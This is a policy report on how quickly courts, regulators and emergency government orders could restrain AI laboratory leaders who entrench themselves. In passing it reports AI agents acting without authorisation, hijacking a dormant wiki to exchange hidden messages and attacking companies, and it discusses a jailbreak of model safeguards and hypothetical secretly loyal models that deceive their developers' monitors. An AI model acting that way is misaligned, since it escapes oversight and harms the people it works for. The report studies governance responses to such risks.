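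The injunction also left the other designation in effect, so contractors still had to keep Anthropic's products out of certain military work. Lin could not block that designation because, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the second statute allows challenges only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where Anthropic had to file a separate case on the same day.

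Lin set aside the designation before her on August 27, but the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25, 200 days after Anthropic sued (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under the statute behind that designation without malicious intent. The dissenting judge thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

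A laboratory's leaders could benefit from the same weakness without planning to. A board that won an order about one model might need another claim or another court to stop the leaders if they also had a second model or had changed the bylaws of a parent company in another state.

### Florida's motion against OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and approval. He had sued the company and Sam Altman in June, partly over ChatGPT's conversations with a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. He also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting its safety, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

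The motion was still pending in mid-November, at least 45 days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The underlying lawsuit had already been delayed because OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, and the judge there sent it back to state court.

Uthmeier has some advantages over a private plaintiff. His office can sue under Florida's consumer protection law without having been injured itself. He argues that he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, and that he can do so by showing he is likely to win the case. But Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that the law provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state". Most of OpenAI's model development happens elsewhere, so a Florida judge might be reluctant to control it.

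Three days before the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. This may have made the request seem less urgent, though OpenAI could resume training whenever it chose. A laboratory's leaders could use the same tactic by voluntarily giving up access to a model for a few weeks and telling the judge the emergency was over.

The judge's court can move faster. On Friday, October 16, the Republican Party of Florida asked a judge in the same county to stop television stations from showing a political advertisement. He refused on Tuesday, according to CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads*, but only because he would not act before hearing the other side. He told the party to serve the defendants and arrange a hearing (WLRN's *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban* (2026)). American judges are especially wary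 of orders that restrict political speech, so the refusal is weak evidence of how they would treat a request to freeze access to a model.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits made an even broader request, asking a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing the most advanced models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits quote the companies' executives on the risk of catastrophe. They also cite recent incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation.

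The nonprofits rely partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs suing under it must show that they have lost money or property, which could itself be disputed. The next day, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

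The suit illustrates how hard it is to get a fast injunction based on a prediction. The judge would have to decide whether future models are likely to cause catastrophic harm, on which the executives and their own researchers disagree, and then weigh that harm against the value of the companies' main products. A case about a chief executive's private use of a model would raise a much narrower question than whether an entire industry should continue.

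### Why documented acts move faster

| Request | Time to the first answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CBS, to stop a shareholder changing the board or bylaws | 2 days | Interim order, cancelled after a day |
| Republican Party of Florida, to stop an advertisement | 4 days | Refused before hearing the other side |
| Anthropic, to stop the federal ban | 17 days | Injunction, suspended for 7 days |
| Florida, to restrict OpenAI's development of models | At least 45 days | None by mid-November |

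Four requests are too few to give a typical time, and they went to different courts under different rules. The CBS and Anthropic cases moved quickly partly because the plaintiffs faced an obvious and immediate threat to their own position and partly because the conduct they challenged was written down. The lawyers could therefore argue about whether it was lawful without first having to establish what had happened.

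A judge can also restore an earlier arrangement more easily than design a new one. Lin's order returned federal agencies to their position on February 27 and left the Department of War free to choose another AI supplier. The judge in Florida's case, by contrast, would have to decide who counts as an independent reviewer, what safeguards that person should demand and which new models need approval.

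Secrecy makes an emergency injunction harder to get. A plaintiff who doesn't know which model the chief executive used can't tell the judge what to prohibit. If the executive denies the allegations, the judge may need technical experts and the company's records to decide who is likely to win. Courts can order the company to produce records early, but its lawyers can object, and the leaders may use the delay to finish the misconduct.

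Florida's motion doesn't directly test how courts handle hidden conduct, because it relies largely on incidents and warnings that OpenAI's own people made public. The motion's slow progress seems to have more to do with its breadth. A narrow request about hidden conduct might move faster, particularly if an insider could supply logs of that conduct.

The *Winter* test requires a plaintiff to show that harm is both likely and irreparable. Leaders who change bylaws leave clear evidence, but a judge may decline to stop the change because she thinks she can reverse it later. If leaders instead make a model secretly loyal, the harm could be irreparable, but the judge would have much less evidence that it is likely. A scheme that combines a quick board vote with the loss of a model's weights might meet the test, if the plaintiff learned of both in time.

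The insider in the earlier hypothetical had evidence that took two days to check, which reduced the response time to nine days. If a court, instead of the recipient, made the decision and issued the order as quickly as Bouchard did, the total would be eight days. At Lin's speed it would be 23 days, or 30 with the seven-day suspension. These totals assume that a willing plaintiff and her lawyers could file as soon as they had checked the evidence. The CBS directors filed a day after rejecting the merger, while Anthropic filed ten days after the President's directive and five days after receiving the letters.

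### The three hypothetical cases in court

Courts are best equipped for disputes over who controls a company, particularly when the leaders lacked the votes for what they did. Suppose OpenAI's or Anthropic's chief executive claimed to have replaced two directors through a vote that was one short of a quorum. The ousted directors could file a section 225 case that day and might have a status quo order within two or three days. They should ask the judge to preserve every saved model and to forbid the new directors to move weights or approve new training. If the ousted directors asked only to keep their seats, the leaders could use the model freely until trial.

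Founders with a majority of the votes are in a much stronger position. Mark Zuckerberg is generally entitled to replace Meta's directors, so removing them wouldn't by itself show wrongdoing. If the directors planned to dilute his votes, *Adlerstein* suggests that they couldn't safely hide the plan from him, and the CBS ruling suggests that a judge would probably let him respond first. The directors would need evidence that he was about to do something the court couldn't undo, such as handing the company's best model to a private firm abroad.

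In the access case, the board should usually vote before anyone goes to court. A chief executive may have general authority to use the company's models, in which case a judge would have to decide whether his private use already breached his duty. If the board withdraws his access in writing and he continues, the company can show the judge that he clearly breached a clear instruction. The vote also makes the company the plaintiff, which avoids a dispute over whether a shareholder may sue on its behalf. With an engineer's sworn statement and logs from that morning, the company's lawyers could seek a restraining order the same day, perhaps without notice to him if they feared he would copy the weights.

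Stopping a laboratory's leader through the courts takes much longer if the directors side with him. A shareholder would have to explain why the board can't be trusted to handle the matter, probably while knowing little about the model. She might eventually persuade a judge, but her case would look more like an ordinary company misconduct dispute, which can take years. An attorney general with power to demand documents might have a better chance if someone had already told that office where to look.

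The loyalty case is the hardest to bring quickly. The engineer may have found suspicious training examples, but the company can reply that they were part of a safety test, and experts could disagree for months about what the model learned. That evidence is unlikely to persuade a judge to halt all training at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a judge who did so would soon face requests for exceptions.

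The judge is more likely to order the company to keep the evidence. The order could require it to save the training data, the logs and every version of the model, and to let a neutral expert examine them under a promise of confidentiality. This would do little harm to an innocent company, so the balance of hardship favours the order even when the allegation is uncertain. The leaders could still use the model, but they would find it harder to destroy the clean older version that the company would need to replace it. An employee told to delete that version would also know that she could be jailed for obeying.

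## Regulators' investigations and reporting deadlines

An employee who has no grounds to sue can still warn a regulator, which can demand records and testimony and then bring a case itself. But regulators usually take a year or more to bring a case. Some laws now require AI companies to report incidents within days, but they don't cover most of what leaders would do to entrench themselves.

### From a complaint to a case

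An American agency starts by sorting its complaints. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year and brought 431 new stand-alone cases. Staff have to read the engineer's warning, decide whether the agency has authority over the conduct and send the warning to the right team. SEC staff can then spend up to 60 days on a preliminary inquiry before they open a full investigation.

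Regulators next demand documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, uses civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. The company's lawyers negotiate with the agency over which records it needs and by when. If they can't agree, the company has up to 20 days to ask the commissioners to cancel or narrow the demand, and the commissioners have 40 days to rule. If the company still refuses, the agency has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The company could therefore withhold the disputed records for two months before the court case began, even if it lost every argument.

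Staff usually question the important witnesses after reading the documents, so a delay in getting the documents also delays the questioning. At the SEC, staff then normally tell the suspects what charges they plan to recommend and allow several weeks for a reply. The commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. The case may settle, which can take months to negotiate, or go to court, where the agency has to prove its claims.

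These steps protect companies from careless accusations. But leaders learn from the first demand that they are under investigation, and the demand doesn't require them to stop anything. An agency that can't wait has to ask a judge for a restraining order, usually with much less evidence than it would like.

### How long investigations take

The SEC took an average of nearly 24 months from opening an investigation to filing a case, according to its enforcement report for 2019. Cases about companies' accounts and disclosures averaged 37 months. The FTC doesn't publish a comparable average for consumer protection, and European Commission cases vary widely, so individual cases are the best guide to how long their investigations take.

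| Investigation | Start | First major result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, Facebook's handling of personal data | March 2018: the FTC confirms its inquiry | July 2019: $5 billion settlement | 16 |
| FTC, Amazon's Prime subscriptions | March 2021 | June 2023: lawsuit | 27 |
| European Commission, Apple's App Store rules | March 2024 | April 2025: €500 million fine | 13 |
| European Commission, the social network X | December 2023 | December 2025: €120 million fine | Almost 24 |

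Some cases take far longer. Amazon settled in September 2025, four and a half years after the FTC began investigating. The European Commission took more than six years to fine Google for favouring its own shopping service.

Most of these cases concerned business practices that had gone on for years, and nobody expected an answer within a week. Regulators can move faster when they have the right to enter and inspect. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories, and inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its failings put patients in immediate jeopardy. The SEC didn't charge the company's founder with fraud until March 2018.

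The laboratory inspectors could enter without first resolving a dispute over documents, and they had written standards for what a blood test should do. No American regulator has either advantage at an AI company. Even so, the agency's findings came four months after Cheung's letter.

### The FTC and the state attorneys general

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites press reports that the inquiry had been under way for months.

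On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands cover documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to question the companies' top executives and to send demands to other organisations later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The inquiry probably took at least two months to reach the point of demanding documents, even though the companies had already publicly admitted the incidents.

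An earlier inquiry was no faster. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information about, among other things, false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. By the end of 2025 the FTC had not announced a case.

State attorneys general have been quicker to sue. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of them served OpenAI with a subpoena. The coalition included 42 states, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026). The subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and models' tendency to flatter their users. OpenAI confirmed the subpoena and said it was cooperating, according to the Daily Tribune's *Growing backlash puts OpenAI in regulators’ crosshairs* (2026). In mid-October, about four months after the subpoena, eight attorneys general sued the company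 under consumer protection laws. Their suit may have grown out of the same investigation.

Florida moved faster still. Its attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April and filed the state's civil lawsuit two months later, in early June, which is about as fast as any regulator has moved against an AI company on evidence of this kind. But filing a suit doesn't by itself stop the conduct, and in November Florida was still waiting for a ruling on its request to restrain OpenAI.

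The state cases are mostly about how products affect the public. None of the subjects in the June subpoena would obviously lead an investigator to ask who inside OpenAI had access to an unreleased model. The attorneys general could ask, but they would probably need a tip from an insider first.

### The European Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' attacks before going public in July, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

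The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on August 26. The safety requests asked how developers secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. A separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

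It isn't entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and under other parts of the Act a company may ignore a simple request. But according to Mondaq, these requests are legally binding, and the provider of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it doesn't reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

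On November 6, 74 days after its first requests, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions while it was still analysing their first answers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In the new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

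If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In November several civil society groups urged European leaders to use all of these powers. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about how they use computing capacity. Such checks would provide useful evidence against a leader running thousands of private agents.

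These months are not a fair measure of the AI Office's top speed, because its powers were three weeks old when it sent the first requests and the attacks it was investigating had already ended. But the two companies had come forward themselves, which may have made its work easier. If verification in the earlier hypothetical took 74 days rather than 14, the response to an insider who knew from the start would take 81 days instead of 21.

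### The deadlines for reporting an incident

Incident-reporting laws are meant to inform regulators before they have to investigate. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Act).

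New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, calls this a marked departure from California's law. The governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that wording, a company could spend weeks deciding whether an incident had occurred without missing the deadline.

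The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
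| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

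Under the code, companies also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. Under the European code, the company would have had five days to report it if the portal had been European and the breach serious enough to be covered.

All these deadlines begin after someone in the company knows about the incident, so they can shorten the reporting stage but not the detection lag. It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company has met them. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked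 German wiki*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the company had reported without undue delay.

### Would leaders' misuse of a model count?

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, actually causes harm;
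- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A chief executive who reserves a model for himself probably does none of these things. He has permission to use it, nobody is hurt, and the model does what he asks. Even if he sent the weights to a friend abroad, the transfer would meet the first definition only if it was unauthorised and someone was injured.

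Secret loyalty comes closest to meeting the last definition. The developer is the company, which is legally separate from its chief executive. If he has a model trained to hide its loyalty from the security team, the model may well be deceiving its developer, even though he wanted it to. But the company would also have to conclude that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk mostly excludes harm that a person directs a model to cause.

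New York's law probably has the same gap. Pozza and colleagues say its final version aligns some key definitions with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The last category could cover misconduct that causes no injury. For example, a leader's agents might break data protection law by gathering private information about a European director's finances or health. The company would still have to recognise the snooping as a serious incident involving its model.

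The bigger problem in Europe is that the Act may not apply to unreleased models at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts even the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting rules. But a Commission official said the Act would apply once a model got out of its testing environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

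That reading would cover agents that attack a European company, but it wouldn't help much if a chief executive's agents stayed on his own company's computers. The Act's preamble also says that the obligations on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. He could claim he was doing internal research, and the Commission would need evidence of what the agents did to answer that claim.

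| Case | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Probably not reportable | Probably not, unless the agents attack outsiders or violate people's rights |
| Loyalty | Perhaps, if the model deceives the company's monitors and raises catastrophic risk | Probably not before it causes serious harm |
| Control | No | No |

Legislators wrote these narrow definitions for disasters. They could add a limited duty, such as reporting when leaders secretly restrict a new model to themselves, without overwhelming regulators. A duty to report every unusual use of a model would produce thousands of trivial filings, such as reports of engineers borrowing computing capacity, and regulators might miss the one about the chief executive.

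### Companies that report on themselves

Even if "incident" were perfectly defined, the duty to report would still fall on the company, which the suspects run. The chief executive can decide that an event wasn't an incident, or choose the people who decide. If only he knows about the event, the deadline may technically have started, but he is unlikely to report himself.

Large developers send California summaries of their own assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. A leader who began a private project the day after a summary went out might have almost three months before the next one. The next summary might also omit the project, since the leader could leave it out of the company's assessments.

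An engineer in California can still report a breach of the company's risk framework, but how useful that is depends on what the framework commits the company to do. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders, how it manages risks from internal use, and what internal governance ensures this happens. If the framework requires two people to approve any copy of the weights and the chief executive makes one alone, the engineer can show a specific breach. A breach would be much harder to show if the framework were vague.

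An insider can also report an incident directly to California's Office of Emergency Services, since its reporting system is open to the public. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, according to the section of the Act reproduced by Counsel Stack. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. Its first annual report, due on January 1, 2027, will give only anonymous totals.

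New York will also accept reports from the public, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. The reporting form will include a question about whether the incident involved a model's internal use. The attorney general will enforce the law together with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Davis Polk), and private citizens won't be able to sue under it. The EU's AI Office also has a whistleblower tool. An engineer who used it would at least reach a body with the power to demand the company's records.

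The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires providers to assign four tasks within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people assigned must have enough money, information and computing capacity. A head of risk assurance who reported to independent directors might notice a private project and have the authority to report it. But the company's management bodies oversee these people, so leaders who control those bodies can choose someone who won't ask about such projects.

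Regulators' access to models also depends on companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its cybersecurity models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet produced access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The AI Office could not yet enforce the Act at that time. It now has more leverage to obtain access to models on the European market, but it would still find it hard to request a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

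### What two attorneys general secured from OpenAI

California and Delaware already have more direct authority over OpenAI because the company began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. To restructure its business, OpenAI needed both states not to object. Their agreements with the company, announced on October 28, 2025, came after nearly a year of talks.

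The agreements secured the foundation's power over the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer, and at least one more foundation director had to be independent of that board within a year. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

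The duty to give notice is the most useful of these terms against entrenchment. To take away the foundation's power over the board, OpenAI's leaders would have to notify the attorney general or break the agreement. She could then take a written promise and a signed resolution to a Delaware judge, who can act quickly on that kind of evidence. The terms contain much less about who inside OpenAI may use a model. A chief executive could reserve one for himself without changing the company's governance.

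The year of negotiation mostly hurt OpenAI, because SoftBank, a major investor, could have cut its planned investment by $10 billion if the company hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. The attorneys general could make demands because OpenAI was waiting for them. In an ordinary investigation, a company can continue what it was doing while the lawyers argue, so the attorneys general may not have the same opportunity again soon.

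The agreements also cover only one company. Neither state has the same power over Anthropic, which has never been a charity, or over Google, Meta and SpaceX.

### The three hypothetical cases

In the access case, the engineer might struggle to find a regulator responsible for the matter. The FTC would want to know how the chief executive's private use of a model hurt consumers. The SEC might be interested if the company had told investors that nobody could use its models without the board's approval. California's attorney general would need a breach of the company's framework or a violation of some other law. Each office could take weeks to decide whether to investigate, and any order would probably come months after the leaders had learned what they wanted.

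On the first day, a regulator can at least send the company a letter telling it to preserve its records. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, so an administrator told to wipe the access logs would have a strong reason to refuse. But the chief executive would keep his access, and he would learn from the letter that someone had talked. The regulator should therefore send the letter once it has copies of the most important logs or has arranged for the board to freeze his access at the same time.

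Regulators have a better chance in the loyalty case, because a secret loyalty may take months to become irreversible. Suppose an engineer gave the AI Office suspicious training examples in the first week, and the office needed six months to evaluate the model and restrict it in Europe. The office might still act before governments and other companies came to depend on the model. But by then the company could have trained several successors, which the office would also have to examine.

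The AI Office would need the training data as well as the finished model. Even a successful European order would leave the leaders free to use the model in California. The company's directors might act to avoid losing European customers, but they would be less likely to if the leaders had chosen them.

In the control case, a regulator usually can't undo a board vote by itself, but securities law can make the vote public. Companies with listed shares must file a notice with the SEC within four business days if control of the company changes, a director leaves or the board amends the bylaws outside the normal shareholder process. This rule covers Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. It would also cover OpenAI once its shares began trading, and Lyn says the company filed confidentially for a listing in June. If the leaders changed the bylaws on a Monday, shareholders should know by Friday. That would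 be too late to prevent the change, but early enough for a shareholder with a good lawyer to challenge it in Delaware before the new board was well established.

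## Government orders that take effect at once

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models about a day after a warning reached senior officials. This is the fastest known government intervention against a frontier model. The department used an emergency order, so it didn't have to give the company a full hearing first. But the order restricted only foreign nationals, so it would have done little to stop American leaders from entrenching themselves.

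### Why US law allows action before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which normally requires notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to act first where delay would be dangerous, for example by destroying rotten food, as long as the owner gets a hearing afterwards.

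In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials believed that the booklet sold with a food supplement called Nutrilite misled buyers about its benefits. A statute let them seize misbranded goods in several places at once, without a hearing, if they had probable cause to believe that the labelling would mislead buyers in a way that harmed them. They made 11 seizures in late 1948, and the distributor argued that it should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed because the distributor could contest every seizure at a trial. The Court accepted that officials might abuse their discretion and that a mistaken seizure could badly hurt a business, but it held that Congress could prefer speed because even a harmless product can injure people who take it as a cure.

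*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) is closer to the problem of entrenchment, because the government had removed a leader from his own institution. In December 1986 a grand jury charged James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. About six weeks later the FDIC suspended him without hearing his side. The statute allowed this if his continued service might threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. If he demanded a hearing, the FDIC had to hold it within 30 days and decide within 60 days after that.

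Mallen said that 90 days was too long to wait. The Court unanimously ruled against him after weighing the harm to him, the government's reasons for the delay and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The indictment counted heavily because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause. An engineer's warning about her chief executive wouldn't be backed by such a finding.

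Under these rulings, the Constitution doesn't always require a hearing before the government acts, but a department still needs a statute that gives it the power to act. Congress has passed such a statute for bank officers, but none that lets a department suspend the chief executive of an AI company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on export laws.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, they were the same underlying model, but Fable had safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations.

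Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to get round Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). They told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Politico, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

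On Friday Bessent met the White House chief of staff and other senior officials to decide what to do. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to the models.

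| Stage of the response | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak | Within two days of the launch |
| Reporting | Jassy tells the White House and Bessent | June 11 |
| Verification and decision | Officials meet and argue with Anthropic | Most of June 12 |
| Order | Lutnick's letter arrives | June 12, 5:21 p.m. |
| Compliance | Anthropic takes both models offline | June 12, by about 10 p.m. |

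Officials acted quickly mostly because they spent little time on verification. Anthropic said they had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. The company found that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing new ones. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

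The administration saw the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that officials had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter that weekend.

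On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and thought they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that about the old safeguards too, the order looks more like a mistake. The department could issue it in an afternoon partly because it left careful testing until afterwards.

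### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Normally, an agency that wants to restrict a new kind of export first publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. The Commerce Department had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

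Lutnick cited two powers. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

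Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A model's weights fit this definition best, but its answers might also fit if they contained information needed to build or use hacking tools.

The difficulty is that customers never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. According to Mayer Brown, the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the counterargument that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, which would make access almost as good as having the weights. But people can also, with difficulty, work backwards from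 a finished program to its source code, and the rules still don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

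These doubts didn't slow Anthropic down, because Lutnick had threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties and the company had strong reasons to repair its relations with the government. Leaders who were close to putting themselves beyond anyone's control would have a stronger motive to resist, and their lawyers could use all these arguments to justify waiting for a judge.

### Who the order would have restrained

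The restriction didn't cover American citizens or lawful permanent residents, so a chief executive in either group could have run thousands of copies of Mythos inside the company. Anthropic cut off its American customers too, but only because it couldn't check customers' nationalities, a problem it wouldn't have with a handful of executives.

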